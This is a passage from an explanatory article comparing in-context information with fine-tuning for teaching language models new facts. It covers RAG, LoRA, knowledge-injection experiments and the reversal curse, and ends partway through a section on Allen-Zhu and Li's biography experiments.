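# New information in the prompt or in the weights: when language models generalise better from context than from fine-tuning

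## Two ways to give a language model new information

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing that ends at some date. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists April 30, 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff. The model therefore lacks information about later events, as well as anything private or obscure that wasn't in its training text.

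Someone who wants a language model to answer questions about new information can put the information in the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it, or train the model further on it. Training changes the model's internal numbers, so the information no longer has to accompany each question. The two methods differ in cost and convenience, but a model with a sentence in its prompt and a model trained on the same sentence can also differ in what they can do with it.

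Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented the fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" for an experiment in *The Reversal Curse*. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) reused it in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Neither the director nor the film exists, so if a model answers questions about Barrington better than chance, the answers must come from what the experimenters supplied.

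### Tokens, weights and the context window

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. "Director" is probably one token, while "Barrington" may be two or three. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the software running the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

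The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the layers that determine what happens to those vectors. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that several of the experiments use, has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model is trained to predict the next token in text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make each actual next token a little more probable. The resulting weights produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but the model contains no list of facts.

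The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data, and lists the company's largest window as one million tokens. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Older models used in many of the comparisons, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, had windows of a few thousand tokens.

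New information is *in context* if the user supplies it in the prompt and the weights don't change, and *in weights* if training has stored it in the parameters and the prompt contains none of it.

### What happens to a sentence in the prompt

Suppose the prompt consists of the Barrington sentence followed by "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, and a transformer relates the question to the sentence by an operation called attention. At each layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a given position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results;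 it comes out large when the lists point in similar directions.) A function called softmax turns the products into shares that sum to one, and the position receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

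So the tokens of the question can attend directly to "Daphne" and "Barrington". Distance adds no steps, since attention connects any two positions in a constant number of operations. The sentence names the director before the film, but this order matters little because the question comes after both names and can draw on either. Once the answer is complete, the program can discard the keys and values it computed from the prompt, known as the key-value cache. The weights have not changed, so if the next person asks about the film without supplying the sentence, the model can only guess.

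In-context learning is the use of documents or worked examples in the prompt to answer something new. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate it with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", after which GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest, though nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. Their explanation is that the parts of a document are related, so a model that predicts text well has to infer from the early part of a document what kind of document it is. Given a prompt, the model in effect weighs the possible themes by how well they fit and predicts accordingly. They prove this for artificial documents generated by a simple statistical process, so it is unclear how much of it applies to real models and text.

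### What happens to a sentence in training

Now leave the sentence out of the prompt and train on it. The training program runs the model over the sentence and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted it:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at place $t$ and $P$ is the probability that the model gave it on the strength of the tokens before. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. For every weight the program works out which direction of change would lower the loss, and it moves all of them a small step that way; the learning rate sets the size of the step. After that the sentence is gone. When somebody later asks about the film, the question arrives alone, and whatever the model retains of Barrington has to come out of the slight difference between the old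 weights and the new ones.

The loss also covers only part of what a reader would learn from the sentence. It has a term for predicting the film's title from Barrington's name, but none for predicting her name from the title. Berglund and colleagues call such an update "myopic" and tentatively suggest that this is why models they trained on "A is B" failed to answer from B to A.

The change also fades. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and tracked the probability of the invented facts from step to step. In their account, each encounter with a fact raises its probability, training on other text lowers it again, and the model acquires the fact if the increases accumulate faster than they fade.

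### Kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of text. Fine-tuning experiments can differ a good deal in their training data and in which weights they update.

Continued pretraining uses raw documents and next-token prediction, like the original pretraining. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) calls it unsupervised fine-tuning and notes that it usually needs a much lower learning rate than the original training to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input and a desired output, such as "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and "A Journey Through Time", and the loss is often computed only on the output tokens. The pairs can carry new facts, as this one does, but many datasets are meant to teach a manner of responding. Ovadia and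 colleagues set that kind of training aside because it improves the quality of a model's answers without necessarily adding knowledge. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model whose scores improve after training on questions and answers may have picked up the format and a few shortcuts rather than the facts.

As for which weights move, full fine-tuning lets all of them. The model starts from weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi$, where the change has as many entries as the model has weights, so every fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 means another 175 billion numbers to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA adds to it the product of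 two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The vector $x$ is the input and $h$ is the output. The trainer chooses the rank $r$, which is usually small. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. In GPT-3, $d$ can be 12,288, so a $d \times d$ matrix has about 151 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304 when $r=4$. After training, one can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the model runs no slower than before.

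Many comparisons use LoRA because it runs on modest hardware. When fine-tuning fails in an experiment, it helps to check whether it was LoRA or full fine-tuning, because LoRA's constraint on the update could be the cause.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The prompt has a practical difficulty of its own: somebody has to know which document to put there. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) hands that job to a search program. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described it as a combination of parametric memory, meaning the weights, with non-parametric memory, meaning a store of documents, and they fine-tuned their models to use the two together. The version that Ovadia and colleagues describe needs no extra training:

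1. Cut the documents into passages, run each one through an embedding model (a separate model that gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors), and store the vectors.
2. When a question comes in, embed it with the same model.
3. Take the dot product of the question's vector with every stored vector and keep the $K$ passages that score highest.
4. Join those passages to the question and give the whole text to the language model.

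Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A question about Barrington is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about her is (0.9, 0.4) and a passage about metals is (0.1, 0.9). The question's dot product is 0.96 with the passage about Barrington and 0.62 with the passage about metals. If $K$ is 1, only the passage about Barrington goes into the prompt.

RAG can thus fail at the search step, before the language model is used. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists its dependence on the document store, the search function and the maximum input length. A RAG score reflects both the quality of the search and how well the model used the results. Experimenters who want to measure only how well the model uses the material can skip the search and put the material in the prompt themselves, as Lampinen and colleagues do with whole training sets. The comparison with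 fine-tuning is data-matched if both methods receive the same information.

### What it takes to know a fact

Knowledge injection means giving a trained model information it lacks, by any route, so that it answers questions about that information better. Ovadia and colleagues put this formally. Take a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of multiple-choice questions with $L$ options each, and let a model's knowledge score $\mathcal{L}$ be the share that it answers correctly. A score above $1/L$, the rate for blind guessing, counts as some knowledge. Injection is then a transformation $\mathcal{F}$ that takes a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a collection of texts $\mathcal{B}$ and produces a model with a higher score:

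$$\mathcal{M}'=\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{B})\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M}',\mathcal{Q}}>\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M},\mathcal{Q}}$$

Fine-tuning and RAG are both choices of $\mathcal{F}$. RAG produces a system made up of the old model and a search program. The definition is convenient but depends heavily on the questions, and a model that reasons well can score above $1/L$ by making educated guesses about a subject that is new to it.

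Test results also depend on whether the questions require the model to recite a training sentence or to use the fact it states. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model that has memorised "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, K.Y." The model completes the sentence when prompted with "Abraham Lincoln was born in", but it may still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Reciting the sentence only requires producing its tokens in the order they appeared in training, whereas answering the question requires retrieving the fact from different wording. If the question is about a real person, even a correct answer may mean only that the same question appeared in the training text.

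The Barrington sentence allows a series of tests that get progressively further from recitation.

| Test | Example | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Complete "Daphne Barrington is the director of" | "A Journey Through Time" |
| Rewording | Which film did Daphne Barrington make? | "A Journey Through Time" |
| Reversal | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Daphne Barrington |
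| Combination with a second fact ("A Journey Through Time" had its premiere in Lisbon) | In which city did Barrington's film have its premiere? | Lisbon |
| Use in a task | Write one line to introduce Barrington at a festival | A line that presents her as the film's director |
| Survival under challenge | The user objects that Barrington is a sculptor and never made a film | The model keeps to its answer |

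Researchers classify these tests differently. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorisation, paraphrase and composition, while O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, use five types of question: recall, paraphrase, application, composition and counterfactual. The categories can also overlap. The question about Lisbon goes from Barrington to the film to the city, so both facts keep their original order. Asking who directed the film that opened in Lisbon would reverse both facts, so it would test reversal as well as composition.

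A challenge tests the two routes somewhat differently. If the Barrington sentence is in the prompt, the context window contains both the sentence and the objection, whereas if the fact is in the weights, the objection may be the only relevant text there. The Barrington fact is also easy for a model to keep asserting, since it doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. Most of the facts that O'Neill and colleagues invent do, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

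### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to score a model is to let it write an answer and compare that with the correct one. Under exact match, the answer counts only if it uses the same words. A second model can grade longer answers, but it needs a clear standard. O'Neill and colleagues grade each answer twice, once leniently and once strictly. One of their questions asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient grade because it states the relevant fact, but fails the strict one because it doesn't say what would happen to the vessel. They call the difference between the two scores the accuracy gap, and a wide gap means that a model can state a fact but can't use it.

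Many of the comparisons avoid free answers and score multiple-choice questions by log-probability. The experimenter appends each option to the question, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice. Take the prompt "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" with four names, and suppose for simplicity that each name is two tokens long. The figures are made up:

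| Option | First token | Second token, given the first | Product | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | −4.61 |
| Uriah Hawthorne | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| Irena Sollow | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| Marlon Quist | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, and the option with the value nearest zero counts as the model's answer, so this model gets the question right. But the four names together account for less than 2% of the probability. If the model had written its answer freely, it would nearly always have produced something else, and exact match would have marked it wrong. Under log-probability scoring, the right name only has to be more probable than the three other options, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

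The same calculation can detect learning too weak to change any answer. Berglund and colleagues compare the average log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. If training on the sentence had taught a model anything about who directed the film, the correct name should have the higher average.

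## Recall of facts: retrieval against fine-tuning in Ovadia et al.

The simplest test of new information is recall, meaning whether a model given a fact can answer a direct question about it. Ovadia and colleagues used this test to compare retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with fine-tuning in a paper posted in December 2023 and published at EMNLP 2024. They gave Wikipedia passages to three small open models, either by RAG or by continued pretraining, and RAG nearly always raised scores more.

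### The questions and the models

Some of the questions came from MMLU, a large collection of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Ovadia and colleagues picked five subjects (anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory) whose questions are short and depend more on facts than on reasoning. For each subject they collected Wikipedia articles to serve as the new information. The models had probably seen much of this material during pretraining, so the MMLU questions mostly test whether seeing it again helps a model recall it.

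To test facts that could not have been in the models' training data, Ovadia et al. created 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They split Wikipedia articles about the events into passages and had GPT-4 write four questions on each passage, then pick the two most specific. People checked the selected questions.

All three models scored above $1/L$, here 0.25, on the news questions before they had received any news. Mistral 7B scored 0.481. Since educated guesses are enough to clear that threshold, the more useful quantity is the change in the score relative to where the model started:

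$$\text{relative gain}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{original score}}$$

The other two models were Llama2 7B and Orca2 7B, a version of Llama2 that Microsoft had trained further to follow instructions and reason. All three models have about seven billion weights. Ovadia and colleagues continued pretraining them on the Wikipedia passages for up to five epochs, or passes through the training text. For RAG, they varied the number of retrieved passages, $K$, from 0 to 5. They scored every answer by log-probability and tested the MMLU questions with either no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or five. This gave 30 rows of MMLU results, one for each combination of the five subjects, three models and two kinds of prompt.

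### The scores

RAG beats fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 MMLU rows. On zero-shot anatomy, for example, Mistral's accuracy rises from 0.556 to 0.681 with RAG and to 0.570 with fine-tuning. Averaged over all 30 rows, RAG adds about six percentage points and fine-tuning about one and a half. The two exceptions are both zero-shot Llama2, where fine-tuning scores higher by 0.487 to 0.467 in astronomy and by 0.390 to 0.380 in chemistry. MMLU has 152 astronomy questions and 100 college chemistry questions, so the differences are three questions in astronomy and one in chemistry.

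The differences on the news questions are much larger. "Paraphrases" in the table means that the training text also included ten rewordings of each passage, written by GPT-4.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama2 7B | Orca2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.353 | 0.456 |
| RAG | 0.875 | 0.585 | 0.876 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.504 | 0.219 | 0.511 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 0.588 | 0.392 | 0.566 |
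| Fine-tuning, then RAG | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.820 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases, then RAG | 0.830 | 0.520 | 0.826 |

For Mistral, the relative gain is 82% with RAG, 5% with plain fine-tuning, 22% with fine-tuning on paraphrases, and 73% with paraphrases and RAG together.

Llama2 lost 38% of its score through plain fine-tuning and ended up below chance. It would have stayed at 0.353 if it had learned nothing from the passages, so the training must have damaged the model. Even with retrieved passages in its prompt, the fine-tuned Llama2 scores 0.326, which is lower than the original model scores without them. Orca2, which descends from Llama2, improved under the same treatment, so it is hard to generalise from the Llama2 result to all fine-tuning. But the result does suggest that continued pretraining on a small corpus can easily go wrong.

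### Why paraphrases helped

In all three models, accuracy on the news questions rose steadily as Ovadia and colleagues added paraphrases. They suggest that a model must be trained on many wordings of a fact before it can reliably use it. Repeating the same wording seems to help much less. Training loss dropped sharply with each new epoch, as expected if the models were memorising the passages, yet plain fine-tuning barely changed Mistral's score. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's distinction between reciting a sentence and retrieving the fact in it.

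More paraphrases also mean more training text, however, so some of the rise could come from longer training. Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a similar possibility with questions and answers instead of paraphrased passages. They trained GPT-4 on either five different questions per fact for six epochs or ten for three epochs, which takes roughly the same amount of training. Using ten questions worked better for all six documents, though for some the difference was only 3–5%. So variety seems to help in itself, and longer training also explains part of the effect.

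### How much the search contributed

The RAG scores in the main MMLU comparison are somewhat inflated. Ovadia and colleagues also list the scores for each value of $K$, and in all 30 rows the RAG score in the main comparison equals the best of these. Choosing the best of several settings by their test scores raises the result partly through luck. If we average over $K$ instead, RAG leads fine-tuning in 24 of the 30 rows, so the finding still holds, but less strongly.

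The news questions gave RAG a bigger advantage. GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the document store, so the store was certain to contain the answer, probably in similar words, and a search for similar text should find it easily. The model then only has to read a few passages and choose among four options, while the fine-tuned model has no such help. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge this close match between questions and passages, and one of their explanations for the result is that RAG, unlike fine-tuning, supplies context relevant to the question. On MMLU, whose questions weren't written from these passages, Mistral's relative gain from RAG averages only about 10%, against 82% on the news. Some of that difference must come from the news being new to the model, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

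Retrieval gives the model the relevant passage, which is fair for somebody building a question-answering service, because finding the passage is what the search program is for. But the result is weaker evidence about whether a model generalises better from information in context than from the same information in its weights. Both models had access to the same documents, and for the model with retrieval, a search program had already removed nearly all the irrelevant ones. A cleaner test would put the entire corpus in the prompt, as Lampinen and colleagues later did with smaller training sets. Llama2's window of about 4,000 tokens was too small to do this with a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

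Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, provide a way to estimate how much depends on the search. They tested 12 models, from 80 million to 11.3 billion weights, on three sets of factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. A typical question is "In what city was Lisa Miller born?" The models wrote their own answers, without the help of seeing four options, and an answer counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted ones.

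For fine-tuning, another language model generated questions and answers from the opening summaries of the relevant Wikipedia pages, and Soudani and colleagues trained the 12 models on these with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. For RAG, they compared ordinary search programs with an "ideal" one that always returned the summary of the right page. The results for Mistral 7B on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, were:

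| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning on generated questions and answers | 30.7% |
| Top page from BM25, which matches words | 49.6% |
| Top page from DPR, which compares embeddings | 60.1% |
| The right summary every time | 80.3% |

With the ideal search, RAG leads fine-tuning by about 50 points. It still leads by 19 points with BM25, which ranked the right summary first for only 40% of the questions. So the quality of the search accounts for a large part of the difference, at least for this model.

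Soudani and colleagues also found that, with ideal search, RAG beat fine-tuning for all 12 models on all three sets of questions. On PopQA, RAG added 45 to 67 points, while fine-tuning added 0.2 (Llama3 8B) to 9.2 (Mistral). When they sorted the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, RAG had its clearest advantage on the least viewed subjects, about which the models presumably knew little to begin with. The search programs also worked better on these subjects, probably because fewer other pages mention them and can be mistaken for the right one.

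One weakness of this comparison is that fine-tuning could only teach facts that the generated questions covered. For example, a summary might give Lisa Miller's birthplace when no training question mentions it. Only the model with the summary in its prompt would then have access to that fact.

### Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using its prompt

In the news experiment, every fine-tuned model did worse with RAG than the corresponding base model with RAG, although a fine-tuned model could have recalled some facts and read the others. Mistral fell from 0.875 to 0.830 even after training on paraphrases.

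Soudani and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the model's size and on which weights the training changes. With ideal search, which puts the right summary in the prompt, QLoRA training raised the PopQA score of StableLM2 (1.6 billion weights) from 76.1% to 82.1%, but slightly lowered that of Mistral (seven billion), from 80.3% to 78.4%. When they trained all of StableLM2's weights on the same questions and answers, it recalled a little more without any passage than it did after QLoRA (25.7% against 21.8%), but its score with ideal search fell to 32.5%.

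Soudani and colleagues conclude that QLoRA preserves the model's ability to reason over the prompt. Full fine-tuning made the model slightly better at recall but much worse at answering from a passage in the prompt, which it could already do. A plausible reason is that every training example was a bare question followed by a short answer, so the model practised answering from its weights but never practised reading a passage first.

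### Training on questions and answers

Ovadia and colleagues did not try supervised fine-tuning to inject knowledge, but suggested that it might help their fine-tuned models. Soudani and colleagues had trained models on questions and answers, but only models with up to 11.3 billion weights. Mecklenburg and colleagues, at Microsoft, could fine-tune GPT-4, which was then among the strongest models.

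They used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, and six Wikipedia articles about sport. Five covered events of 2023, such as the Cricket World Cup and the Super Bowl. The sixth, a control, covered the 2018 football World Cup, which took place before the training data ended. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of the questions about the 2018 World Cup but at most 24% of those about any of the 2023 events.

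Their first method had GPT-4 write questions and answers about each section of an article until the pairs totalled one, five or ten times the section's length. Training with LoRA on the smallest of these sets more than doubled accuracy on every new event, and training on the five-times set raised it considerably further. Going from five to ten times barely raised accuracy for some events and lowered it for the 2018 World Cup.

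The reason may be that GPT-4 repeatedly generated questions about the same facts. When Mecklenburg and colleagues broke the articles into single facts, such as "India had a 302-run win against Sri Lanka", they found that about 20% of the facts had no matching question even in the largest training sets, while one fact in the overview of an article had more than 25. The test questions missed the same facts, because GPT-4 had generated them by the same procedure. On a new test that covered every fact, the models trained on the five-times sets scored 13% to 37% lower, in relative terms.

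So they generated ten questions for each fact instead, and accuracy now rose at every step for every event. The new training sets also contained about twice as much text, so the comparison with the first method isn't entirely fair. No fine-tuned model overtook RAG with either method. With the first method, the models came within 16% of RAG. With ten questions per fact, the gap to RAG on the new events was about as large as the gap between GPT-4 without fine-tuning and RAG on the 2018 World Cup. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the models the new facts roughly as well as pretraining had taught GPT-4 about a famous older event.

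Fine-tuning probably scored lower than it could have, because Mecklenburg and colleagues hadn't optimised the training settings. Doubling the number of epochs raised some scores by 10 to 15 points. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) still described RAG's performance as hard to match with supervised fine-tuning, and reported that a form of context distillation did better than standard fine-tuning.

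### Closing the gap with more varied text

In the news experiment, Mistral still scored far below RAG after training on ten paraphrases, but its scores were still rising. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) used more paraphrases in a similar experiment, reported in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. They trained the chat version of Llama2 7B on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and asked it 468 questions about them. The model wrote free-form answers, which another language model compared with the correct ones.

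Plain continued pretraining now gave a modest improvement instead of a collapse. This supports the suspicion that the earlier damage to Llama2 came from the particular training run, although the chat version is a somewhat different model. Abonizio and colleagues also added up to 40 rewritten versions of each article. With a paraphrasing prompt adapted from Ovadia and colleagues, accuracy kept rising and approached that of RAG with 512-token chunks. With four prompts, which asked for simple, encyclopaedic, terse and question-and-answer versions, accuracy reached about the level of RAG with whole articles. This was only a few points below a model that always had the right article in its prompt.

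This is the strongest evidence against a general reading of the 2023 result. On direct questions about a small set of articles, even an old seven-billion-weight model can come close to RAG without any article in its prompt if it has trained on enough versions of them. The top score may be slightly inflated, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the rewritten articles, so some of its training questions may have resembled the test. Without the question-and-answer versions, accuracy fell back to about the level of simple paraphrasing. Llama2's own paraphrases worked about as well as GPT-4o's. Other researchers have since rewritten training text on a far larger scale.

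Forty versions of an article are a lot of text for a few facts, and the extra training tended to lower the models' scores on unrelated tests. Abonizio and colleagues ran each model on seven such tests of knowledge and common sense. A little training on the news raised the average score, perhaps because the tests used log-probability, which suited a model fresh from next-token prediction, but the average tended to fall as the amount of training text grew. RAG did worse than most of the trained models on these tests because the search program added a news article to every question, even when the question had nothing to do with the news. A system that searched only when needed would avoid much of that loss, whereas the forgetting caused by training remains in the model's weights.

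### Memorised answers and reworded questions

Many people who fine-tune a large commercial model can't choose among these methods, because they upload examples to a company's service and get a trained model back. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested such services in autumn 2024. They fine-tuned three OpenAI models and two Google models on short questions and answers, with the default settings and up to 30 epochs. They had no RAG condition, so the results can't show whether RAG or fine-tuning is better, but they do show how much better a model can memorise its training examples than learn the facts in them.

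One dataset asked about news from September 2024. Another described invented people, with six facts about each, such as weight, occupation and favourite colour. Wu and colleagues tested the models on the training questions themselves, on rewordings, and on questions that needed the facts for something else. They report each model's best score over the different numbers of epochs:

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
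|---|---|---|---|
| News, training questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| News, date moved to the future | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Invented people, training questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Comparing two invented people | 30% | 29% | 39% |

GPT-4o correctly answered every training question about the news but only 56% of the reworded ones. The rewording also changed the instructions around the questions, so a model might fail because the whole prompt differed from the training prompt. That is still a failure to recall the fact, and users will not reproduce the training prompt either.

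The changed dates show that some correct answers depended on little more than familiar wording. After training, a model could correctly say that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When asked about the same day in a future year, it gave the same answer, though it should have said that it couldn't know.

The smallest OpenAI model may have done best because small models learn such facts more easily, as Wu and colleagues suggest. The default settings may equally have suited it better, since OpenAI didn't disclose how its service trained the models. The two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, reproduced at most 6% of even the training answers in these two datasets. This probably reflects a training procedure too weak to change the models' answers. It isn't evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve at its best, and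 the services and models tested are now two years old.

The questions about pairs of people, such as whether one is heavier than the other, required the model to recall two facts and compare them. Before training, the three OpenAI models answered 34% to 37% of these questions correctly. Training raised GPT-4o's score by five points and lowered the other two models' scores by six or seven, although all three could recite nearly all the facts involved.

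## Answering a fact in the reverse direction

A reworded question usually runs in the same direction as the training sentence, from Daphne Barrington to her film. A reversed question names the film and asks for Barrington. Models that learned the fact through fine-tuning nearly always fail to answer the reversed question, but most models answer it easily when the fact is in the prompt.

### Which facts have a reverse

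In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) write a fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its reverse as $B\,R^{-1}\,A$, where $R$ is a relation and $R^{-1}$ is its inverse. A model succeeds at reversal if it has learned only $A\,R\,B$ and can produce $A$ when given $B$ and $R^{-1}$. In the Barrington example, $R$ is "is the director of" and $R^{-1}$ is "has as its director".

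Researchers often shorten this to "A is B" and "B is A". The shorthand works for Barrington because the description fits only one person, but it fails for "dogs are mammals", whose valid inverse is "mammals include dogs". Comparisons also need a new word, since "A is heavier than B" becomes "B is lighter than A". A model is correct not to simply swap the two names in such sentences. Some reversed questions also have several correct answers, since a mother can have three children and many people share a birthday.

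### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, Barrington among them, and divided the pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group the name always came before the description, and in the second the description came first. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. Every sentence also had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this and tested it on the first two groups with new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these exact-match scores:

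| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The scoring is a less likely explanation for the zeros, because in 12 training runs on four sizes of GPT-3, the correct name was never detectably more probable than a random one. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse.

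Training the smallest GPT-3 on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help it answer in the reverse direction, and neither did other training settings. Llama-1 7B also failed under full fine-tuning, so the cause can't be LoRA's constraint on the weight update.

They also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts, because GPT-4's training data is unknown and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent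 than the child.

### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues then gave GPT-3 the invented facts in the prompt. Each prompt contained three worked examples of reversal, followed by a fact and the reversed question. The three larger models, from 1.3 to 175 billion weights, answered every question correctly in both directions. The smallest, with 350 million, made one mistake in 60.

This task was much easier than the fine-tuned models' task, because the relevant fact came right before the question and the model only had to copy a name or description from it. Still, the result shows that GPT-3 could handle the inverse relation, so the fine-tuned models must have failed for some other reason. Lampinen and colleagues later ran a data-matched comparison.

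Very small models can fail at reversal even in context. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, was given a sentence about a father and son and then a reversed statement to complete. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Mistral largely avoided this error, which suggests that models acquire in-context reversal with enough pretraining.

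### Why next-token training teaches one direction

Training on the Barrington sentence rewards a model for predicting the film from her name, but not for predicting her name from the film. Because her name comes first in the sentence, the loss terms for it can only make "Daphne Barrington" more probable at the start of a document.

Jeon and colleagues, adapting an earlier proof, trace the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on a two-token text, $A$ followed by $B$. The model stores associations between tokens in a matrix $Y$, where $Y_{B,A}$ is the score for output $B$ given input $A$. All entries start at zero. Training on $AB$ changes only the column for input $A$, and the probability of $B$ after $A$ approaches 1. A reversed question has $B$ as its input, so it uses the column for $B$, which is still zero. Every token in the vocabulary therefore gets the same probability, which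 for $A$ in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 0.002%, however long the training lasts.

A real model has many layers and starts from pretrained weights, so an update for Barrington could also change how the model represents the film. GPT-3's log-probabilities suggest this doesn't happen to any useful degree.

When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a stored association from film to director. When it processes the title in the sentence, attention can add information about Barrington, whose name comes earlier. When it reaches the title again in the question, it can attend to the first occurrence, pick up that information and copy her name. These operations work for any names, including ones the model has never seen.

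### Storing, extracting and searching for facts

A short fine-tuning run may be too little training for a model to answer a fact in the reverse direction. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this limitation by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work.

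They first asked questions in the original direction, such as where Forger worked. After the model had trained on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, it answered 9.7% correctly, although it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. Even a larger model failed when it had seen only one biography per person, repeated 1,350 times.

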